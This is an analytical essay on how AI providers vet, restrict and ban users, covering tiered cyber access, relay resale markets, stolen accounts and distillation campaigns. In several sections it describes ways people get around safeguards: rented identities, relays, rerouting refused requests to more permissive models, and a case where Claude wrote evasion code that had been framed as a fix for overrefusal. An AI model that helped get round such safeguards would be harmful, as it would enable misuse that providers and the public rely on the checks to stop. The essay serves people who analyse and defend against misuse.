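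Identity checks also make it harder for a banned user to open a second account, because the provider knows who owned the first. A person with a career to lose may hesitate to misuse a service under their own name, but a state hacker whose government would never extradite them has less to fear. Checks do little against someone who rents another person's identity, which is one of several ways around them.

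### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals when doing security work, while a limited set of organisations got models with looser restrictions. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with additional tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could, for example, help analysts look for malware in a compiled program without its source code.

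By May there were three levels of access.

| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | General work, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger verification and account controls | Penetration testing and other specialised, authorised work |

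OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with a published security flaw. When asked to write a working exploit, the standard model either triggered a warning or declined and offered safer ways to check for the flaw. The model with Trusted Access wrote the exploit for use in a test environment but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also agreed to run it against the live website. The sample request contained no proof that the user owned the website, so at this level OpenAI relies heavily on prior vetting, limits on approved uses and monitoring. OpenAI's safeguards for verified defenders still block malicious activity such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

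GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share one underlying model. In either case, someone who jailbroke the public version could get much of the capability that the vetting was supposed to protect. Verified access does not replace good filters on the public model, because people who fail the vetting can still use that model.

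Attackers also have a reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI announced in May that individuals using its most capable and permissive models for security work would have to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June. From 1 September, according to Biometric Update, individual members of the programme also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential held on a physical device such as a security key. An attacker who learns the account's password still cannot log in without the device. Members who do not comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with the standard level of access. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

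The document check connects a person to an account, and the passkey makes it more likely that the same person is using the account later. Neither stops a verified member from misusing the account or giving the passkey to someone else.

The best case for OpenAI's approach is that attackers can strike anyone, so defenders of every size need good tools. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). OpenAI wants to use clear, objective criteria and automate more access decisions over time. A source told Axios that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

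OpenAI has still had to choose who gets access. It initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The document check also excludes people who lack a suitable identity document or cannot safely give their name, such as a researcher investigating spyware used by their own government. Others may qualify but not want to give their documents to a contractor.

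### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Anthropic named launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out, so everyone else went without its ordinary abilities as well as its hacking abilities.

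On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

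The argument for keeping the group so small is that each partner protects many people, while each additional user is another possible source of a leak. The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. According to Anthropic, the slowest part of the work by then was verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws. Giving the model to many more people to search for flaws might therefore have added to the backlog without making software safer much sooner.

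But this left out most of the organisations that need protection. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 did, the roughly 200 partners would have been one in a thousand. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it gets no help with its own neglected systems. Choosing partners by the scale of a possible disaster also favours large companies, some of which sell security products that compete with those of firms Anthropic did not choose.

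Delaying access also has a downside. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Glasswing gave its partners time to prepare, but an organisation that waited nine months for access could have lost most or all of it.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. By November 2026, Anthropic was inviting security teams and life scientists to apply for verified access, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as available to vetted organisations through these programmes. OpenAI has become more cautious about its models' strongest abilities. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company had decided to restrict the model's advanced hacking features. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a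 small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws, so the company's vetting now controls access to new abilities as well as to models that refuse fewer requests.

### Customers whose use the provider cannot see

Vetting is less useful if the provider cannot see what a customer does afterwards. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. A bank or hospital may want this to protect confidential records, but investigators then cannot search weeks of past use for signs of misuse.

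OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to its more permissive models. It had the same concern about people who use its models through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request. An honest, easily identified defender can therefore still lose access because of how their employer buys AI.

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It is developing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on requests and answers that stay in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible security customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. The exception spares trusted customers from choosing between zero data retention and access to the model, but it lets some of them use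 Anthropic's most capable hacking model without leaving a record the company can search later. The new system should reduce that problem, provided neither a dishonest customer nor an intruder can tamper with the stored data.

### When to suspend or ban

A blocked request is poor evidence for a ban, especially when the filter has a wide safety margin, meaning that it blocks more harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones. Anthropic's usage policy states that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Suppose users send ten harmful requests. A filter with a narrow margin blocks nine of them along with 91 harmless requests, so 9% of the blocked requests are harmful. A filter with a wider margin blocks all ten but also 990 harmless requests, so the share falls to 1%.

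Suspension is useful when the possible harm is serious but the evidence is incomplete. It stops the activity while a person reviews the case, and the provider can restore the account if the suspicion was wrong. During the review, however, an innocent customer loses whatever work depended on the account. If a review that should take a day lasts a month, the suspension may do as much damage as a ban.

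A ban is also meant to apply to the person, whichever account they use. Anthropic's rules forbid banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and forbid others from giving them access. To enforce this, the provider has to know which accounts the same person controls. If the provider links accounts wrongly, one mistaken ban can spread to other people's accounts.

Providers must then choose whether to ban the first account they are sure of or wait until they have found the others. Suppose a threat actor does ten units of harm a day, spread across ten accounts, and can move the work freely between them. Banning one account doesn't reduce the harm, because the actor moves that work to the other nine. If investigators take five days to find all ten accounts and then ban them together, the actor does 50 units of harm in the meantime. If the actor then needs 20 days to rebuild,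 the bans prevent 200 units.

If investigators miss a few accounts and those can do all the work, the provider has lost 50 units by waiting and gained nothing. This is close to what happened with the first pool of accounts tied to Alibaba. Waiting makes sense only when investigators have a good chance of finding almost all the accounts and the harm builds up slowly, as it does in distillation or a long propaganda campaign. If the next answer could help someone build a bomb or break into a hospital, the provider should cut access at once, even if it may learn less.

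While they investigate an account, providers can block its most dangerous requests, slow it down or send risky questions to a weaker model. But a visible restriction may warn the actor. For example, Fable 5's users are told when a request has been blocked, which is fair to innocent people but also gives threat actors useful information.

### Excluding organisations, regions and owners

Banning a whole organisation requires evidence about the organisation itself. One employee may have acted alone, and several accounts at the same company may be unrelated. The case for a ban is stronger when internal documents name the managers who ordered the work, or when the misuse continues after the provider has warned the organisation. If a university lab misuses a model, banning the lab is easier to justify than banning the university.

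Anthropic also restricts access by ownership. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already unable to use its commercial services when it extended the restriction in September 2025, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. Some Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred organisations that are controlled from an unsupported country through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

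Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and that a foreign subsidiary may not be able to resist pressure on its parent. It also feared that such companies would use Claude to build products for hostile armed forces, or distil it to compete with American and allied firms. Preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's own business. But the rule lost it customers, and an executive discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

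Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China. This change, which Semafor called the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, extended the refusal to companies elsewhere based on who owns them. A subsidiary in Singapore with a 60% owner in Beijing loses access even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. A company with a 40% Chinese owner falls below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic can still exclude it if the owner controls it in some other way.

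An ownership rule takes less work to apply than an investigation, because company registers can supply much of the evidence. It can also stop a threat actor before any misuse occurs. However, it excludes many people who have done nothing wrong, such as a German engineer who uses Claude at a Chinese-owned car parts maker, and it misses many wrongdoers, such as a privately owned European contractor that works for Chinese intelligence. The engineer cannot regain access by behaving well, because the exclusion depends on who owns the company.

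The regional policy is in some tension with Anthropic's usage policy, which focuses on how people use its products and does not categorically prohibit any industry. It can be defended as a judgement about legal risk, since the company cannot know in advance which subsidiary a government will pressure, but a 50% threshold is a rough measure of that risk. A provider could reduce the harm to innocent users by allowing exceptions for low-risk work, but this would require reviewing each case more closely, which is the work the rule was meant to avoid.

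Rules based on nationality are even harder to enforce. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it complied with the US order of June 2026 by suspending both models for everyone.

### Holding back new models

Withholding a model from the public requires no judgement about any particular user, but it restricts legitimate users too. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in the autumn it went further by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, described the pause in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

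This pause on releases is separate from Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, though Johnson treats the two as the same event. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The pause on releases concerns misuse by customers and depends on the classifiers, so it could be shorter or longer.

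In June, Anthropic had faced a similar problem and made the opposite choice. It released Fable 5 with imprecise biology filters and accepted many false positives, because waiting would have delayed public access to the model's other abilities by weeks or months. That approach works only if broad filters catch nearly all dangerous requests. As models become more capable, each dangerous request the filters miss can do more harm, and broadening the filters further makes the model less useful to legitimate users.

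The pause denies threat actors the new abilities without requiring Anthropic to identify any of them. They can still use the existing models, however, and honest customers are delayed just as long. Anthropic can end the pause whenever it judges the classifiers good enough, so customers and outside experts would need to see the test results and the standard to know whether the company had met it.

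## How excluded users return through resellers and stolen accounts

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, Anthropic found the developers using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator could recover so quickly because a large trade supplies accounts to people and companies that American AI providers exclude.

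### How the resale trade works

A relay, which people in the trade call a transfer station, sells customers its own keys. It forwards their requests through a pool of accounts, so the AI company sees the relay's location instead of the customers'.

Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain behind the relays. Some suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, while others provide the foreign phone numbers and payment methods that sign-up requires. Relay operators spread requests across the accounts and replace any that the AI company bans. Their customers include programmers, businesses and smaller resellers. Most participants do only one or two of these jobs, so banning a relay's accounts leaves its suppliers and customers in place. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours.

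Resellers make little effort to hide. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) reports that such resellers advertise on public websites and take payment in yuan.

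Relays are also much cheaper than the official services. Qian found that they usually charge one yuan per dollar of official credit, a discount of about 86% at seven yuan to the dollar. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) gives a more extreme example of $3,333 of Anthropic credit priced at 425 yuan, which is about 0.13 yuan, or just under two US cents, per dollar of credit. Lenhard presents this as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. The ten cheapest relays he tracked had median discounts of 94% to 98%, which fits the corrected price.

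Operators save money partly by exploiting the AI companies' own offers, such as free trial credit, student discounts and flat-rate subscriptions split among several customers. People using stolen payment cards supply some of the accounts, though Qian could not establish how many. Operators can also cheat their customers by passing off a cheaper model's answers as an expensive one's. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 relays and found this was widespread. Tom's Hardware reported that access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official service scored nearly 84%. A banned hacker who returns through a relay may therefore get a much weaker model than the one they lost.

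A relay operator can earn more by keeping customers' conversations and selling them. Programmers' conversations with a strong model are useful for training because they contain real problems and solutions that someone has checked. Some Chinese developers said these sales were the real source of profit and that cheap access was just a way to attract customers. When Qian wrote about the trade in spring 2026, nobody had verified that operators were systematically keeping and selling conversations.

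Anthropic has since reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors' material came from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations. A company that buys conversations this way does not need a Claude account to collect them, so it has no account for Anthropic to ban.

### Measuring the relays

The best independent measurements come from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security threats. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). The relays were spread across 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of them.

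The researchers examined one cluster of relays on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the cluster, uploading about 14 terabytes of data and downloading more than 7.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. That could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not see the prompts or answers, so they could not tell whether the traffic was distillation. Ordinary programming might produce a similar ratio, because coding tools often send long files with a request and get back a short edit.

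The count covers servers, and one operator may run many of them. It may also have missed much of the market. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one freely available program or its predecessor, whereas almost every relay Lenhard examined ran one of two other programs. He notes that the programs he found have legitimate uses, such as sharing a company's accounts among its staff. The figures show that relays are numerous and widely dispersed, but not how many people use them or how many of those people are threat actors.

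### Stolen accounts

Criminals also set up relays using stolen access to AI models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, which says a business can be left with a $100,000 bill in minutes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the stolen credentials and victims who faced hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills.

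A stolen account passes many of the checks a provider makes on new customers because it has a real owner, a payment history and perhaps a verified identity. Spending limits and alerts can reduce the damage, but the customer usually has to set them low enough to detect theft yet not so low that they interrupt its own work.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known users of relays are Chinese AI developers that Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

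Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against Claude (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). The letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's September report gave much larger totals.

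| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

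The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. If the June letter counted all of Alibaba's traffic up to 5 June, the company averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day over the following eight weeks, more than three times its earlier rate. Or Anthropic may have found more of the earlier traffic after sending the letter.

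Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train its Qwen models, and used Claude for its own AI research. The campaign ran mainly through a pool of accounts that Anthropic banned and a second pool that replaced it.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and showed them Claude's answers. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests from selected customers who were using certain coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but did not show the customers Claude's answers.

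MiniMax went further and set up its own relay. Anthropic found that a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax was selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations for training. The choice of models alone doesn't prove this, because selling relay access is profitable in itself, but MiniMax's earlier campaign makes the inference more plausible.

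All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying records. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation shortens rivals' development and may let them charge less, so the company has a commercial reason to oppose it. Other American companies have made similar accusations. Just Security notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek staff of evading its access restrictions, and that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. These accounts make the general practice more believable but do not confirm Anthropic's totals.

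The accused companies have given few public answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

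Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg after the September report, and DeepSeek had not replied to a request sent outside business hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). The day before Anthropic's report came out, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US agencies' accusations and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry did not address the alleged use of false accounts.

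### Why a volume limit is not enough

Limiting how many requests each account can send in a day would be a simple defence, but it would work against only some of these campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
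| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |

A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have stopped most of Alibaba's traffic at its peak. It would have had little or no effect on Moonshot's forwarded requests if Moonshot spread them evenly across accounts. These comparisons use averages, so some accounts may have been much busier. A limit low enough to catch an account sending six requests a day would also catch a large share of ordinary customers, and even a limit of 100 would interrupt programmers whose AI agents work through long tasks.

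Alibaba could also have adapted by using more accounts. At 100 requests per account, making 3 million exchanges a day would have taken 30,000 accounts, not many more than Anthropic counted between April and June. The limit would have forced Alibaba to get and maintain over eight times as many accounts as it used at its peak. That would have cost more, but a large technology company might have paid.

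Moonshot's forwarded requests totaled about 30,000 a day across the accounts involved, the vast majority to Anthropic's Opus models. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can tell that their combined volume is suspicious.

The contents of the requests may not reveal the link. A distiller that invents its own prompts tends to repeat itself, and Anthropic looks for the same narrow task sent thousands of times across coordinated accounts. Moonshot's forwarded requests came from real customers with many purposes, so they probably looked much more like ordinary use.

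### Banning whole pools

Anthropic now tries to attribute a group of relay accounts to an organisation before banning them, so that it can act against all of them at once. Technical traces from earlier banned accounts can help with attribution. The relay account used for the poxvirus grant application was new and had a randomly generated email address, but its operator logged in through the same connections as a previously banned group of accounts.

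Reserve accounts like those in Alibaba's second pool are harder to find, because an account that has sent few requests leaves little behaviour to compare. It may still share a payment method or registration date with the active accounts. A ban can also expose the reserve accounts, because the banned accounts' traffic soon reappears on other accounts with the same patterns. A provider that watches for this could ban the second pool sooner than the first, though Anthropic has not published how long either pool lasted.

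Attributing a pool of accounts to one organisation can also be misleading, because several customers may share it. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, for example, shared some of the accounts linked to Alibaba. Banning the whole pool stops all of its customers, but evidence that it carried Alibaba's traffic does not show that they all worked for Alibaba.

A provider can make copied answers less useful even when it cannot find every account. Anthropic gives users a summary of Claude's internal reasoning instead of the full text, and added another technical barrier for new API accounts with Fable 5.1. Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way past earlier protections, so these measures need repeated updates. Honest customers also see less of how the model reached an answer.

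### Identity checks for suspicious accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. It can require this proof when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an excluded country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This is less harmful to innocent customers than banning every suspicious account, because they can pass the check and keep working.

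Relay suppliers can get around an identity check by faking the document and the face, or by paying a real person to complete it. Qian reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to do this. As a precedent, she cites an underground market for Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises, in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30.

If a verified identity cost $30 and an account lasted ten days before a ban, the identity would add only about a third of a cent to the cost of each request for an account sending 860 requests a day. For an account sending six a day, it would add 50 cents per request, which could easily eliminate the relay's discount. Identity checks are therefore most effective against operators who spread requests across many accounts, and volume limits against those who use each account heavily. If accounts were also limited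 to 50 requests a day, the identity would add at least six cents to each request.

The checks may miss the users they would deter most, because Anthropic asks only selected users for proof and an account sending six requests a day from Singapore may not attract attention by itself. Linking accounts first also helps here, because suspicion about one can trigger a check on all the others.

People who sell their identity documents and images of their faces may suffer much worse consequences than the relay operator. Criminals can reuse the documents and images to open bank accounts or commit fraud, leaving the person pictured to face the legal consequences. A provider that demands more identity checks may unintentionally increase this trade.

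### Hosting and payment companies

Team Cymru gave the affected AI companies the addresses of the relays it found. The companies can block these addresses or look for accounts that connect from them. Both methods will miss relays that pass requests through other servers, because the AI company sees only the last address in the chain. Operators can also rent new servers. Even if the largest hosting company removed every relay it hosted, almost nine in ten relays would remain.

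Payment companies could act when customers pay a relay, but these payments often go through the Chinese services WeChat and Alipay, over which American companies have little influence. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% also accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after American companies release new models. It could not confirm the cause, but the timing gives providers a reason to watch new accounts more closely after a launch.

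The relay or its suppliers also have to pay the AI company, unless they use stolen access or free credit. AI companies have more control over these payments, because they can refuse types of card that fraudsters often use and look for cards that many accounts share. They also have a financial reason to do so, since some fraudsters reverse their card payments after using the service. However, refusing certain types of card can exclude legitimate customers who have only a prepaid or virtual card.

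None of these measures would shut down the trade by itself. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that anything could, while Feldman and colleagues argue that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers, possibly including sanctions. Providers can still make a relay less reliable and more expensive. That may put off casual users, but a state-backed group or a large AI developer can pay more and keep several suppliers.

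### Ordinary people who use relays

Many people who use relays are not threat actors. Qian lists students, professors, technology workers and hobbyists among the customers. She acknowledges using Claude from mainland China herself, through a VPN rather than a relay. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. These users break Anthropic's location rules, but their work may be harmless.

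Harmless customers' traffic on a shared account makes threat actors harder to find. The user who drafted the poxvirus application did so in about an hour, on a shared account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. If Anthropic closes such an account, the harmless customers lose access along with the one it was worried about, and all of them can look for another relay.

A relay's operator can also read what customers send, and sell it or use it for blackmail. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about privacy breaches and illegal data trading by relays. Relays that don't follow China's registration rules for AI services are illegal there, so both the Chinese and US governments have reasons to act against them. But according to Qian, China has shown little interest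 in keeping its developers away from American models.

American companies could offer verified individuals in excluded countries a limited service for low-risk work. Fewer ordinary customers would then need relays, leaving threat actors with less traffic to hide in. But this would conflict with Anthropic's concern that the Chinese state can compel people and companies to cooperate. Some customers would also keep using relays to save 90%, even if they could buy access legally.

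Some people use Claude through fraudulent accounts without knowing it. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company gave internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies to what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot forwarded it all to Claude. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that this could happen.

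## Whether cutting access reduces harm when other models are available

A ban can keep a threat actor out of a model for good and still achieve little, because the actor may do the same harm with another model. To estimate how much harm a restriction prevents, a provider can compare what the actor would do with the frontier model and without it:

Benefit = p × (F − A) − L

Here p is the chance that the exclusion holds. (In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that a user is a threat actor.) F is the expected harm if the actor keeps the frontier model, A is the expected harm if the actor uses the best alternative, and L is the loss to legitimate users. If the exclusion fails, the expected harm returns to F and the formula assigns no benefit to the exclusion. This slightly understates the benefit, because regaining access takes the actor time and money.

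Two invented examples show how much depends on the gap between F and A.

| | Large gap: a gang whose AI agents break into networks | Almost no gap: a propagandist who writes fake news |
|---|---|---|
| F, harm with the frontier model | 1,000 | 100 |
| A, harm with the best alternative | 200 | 95 |
| p, chance that the exclusion holds | 50% | 50% |
| L, loss to legitimate users | 50 | 50 |
| Benefit | 350 | −47.5 |

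If the provider improved its enforcement enough to keep excluded actors out 90% of the time, the benefit would rise by 320 units for the gang but by only 2 for the propagandist. Against the propagandist, the provider would do better to reduce L, the harm to legitimate users. Closing one correctly identified account might lower L to only 1 unit, which would turn the net loss into a net gain of 1.5. When good alternatives exist, a narrow ban may therefore be worthwhile even if a broad restriction is not.

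The gap can also be negative, because F depends on the frontier model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Claude refused most of the Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, and Anthropic could see what the developer was doing. An open-weight model without safeguards would probably have refused far fewer, with no provider watching. A ban that pushes someone to such a model increases harm if they gain more from the missing safeguards than they lose in capability.

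### What happened when actors met a restriction

Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills is a clear case of displacement. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect solutions from Fable, a leading American model. Anthropic found that Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable and took the puzzles to another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards, and that they used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Fable's safeguards worked, but the other company's model may have been nearly as useful to Zhipu, in which case blocking access to Fable had little benefit.

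The platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude moved individual requests, rather than whole projects, to other models. Its developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the ban in May 2026, they changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the problem as excessive refusals. Anthropic could still observe some of the scientists' ordinary work, including editorial help with the chikungunya research, but the requests it most wanted to see were going to other models.

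In another case, a restriction seems to have reduced the help a user got. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less than a more capable model would have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, and the researcher may have taken harder questions to other providers. Still, the case suggests that not everyone who is blocked finds an equally good substitute.

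The studio behind the fake dating apps used several companies' models at once. Claude ran more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A small model from another company suggested replies for the studio's paid workers and rated the attractiveness of faces, and an image model produced the personas' pictures. The studio could probably have replaced Claude quickly, because it already knew how to obtain and combine models from several companies, and many models can carry on a companion-style conversation. But the models it used did different jobs, so using them together doesn't show that the studio switched after losing access.

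Sometimes the timing of a ban matters more than whether other models are available. Mali's surveillance platform, which monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards, was already running without Claude when Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it. A ban early in that work might have delayed the platform or made it less capable.

Propaganda operations often have little effect even with a frontier model. The French agency LKM Company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic put the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far propaganda spreads. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category, largely because its radio station gave it an audience. Claude helped write the scripts, but the station could have kept broadcasting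 with human writers.

### Hackers who can choose between models

Google's investigators have also found groups that use more than one model. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a case from it in which a China-linked group asked several models to write attack code, draft deceptive emails and fix errors. If one provider bans such a group, the group can move that work to the other models.

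A different China-linked group tried to use Gemini to design an agent that would explore networks, but it never got beyond attempts to build the framework, according to CyberInsider. Google disabled accounts and other assets in several of the campaigns it reported, but that doesn't show whether the groups continued with other models.

By 16 November, the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had reported that threat actors increasingly used autonomous frameworks, which coordinate several AI agents. These frameworks make it easier to switch models because they hold the attacker's working method. An attacker who loses access to one model can often connect another.

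Eight days later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, described the same trend in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency largely blamed the wide availability of attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally designed these frameworks to test defences. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

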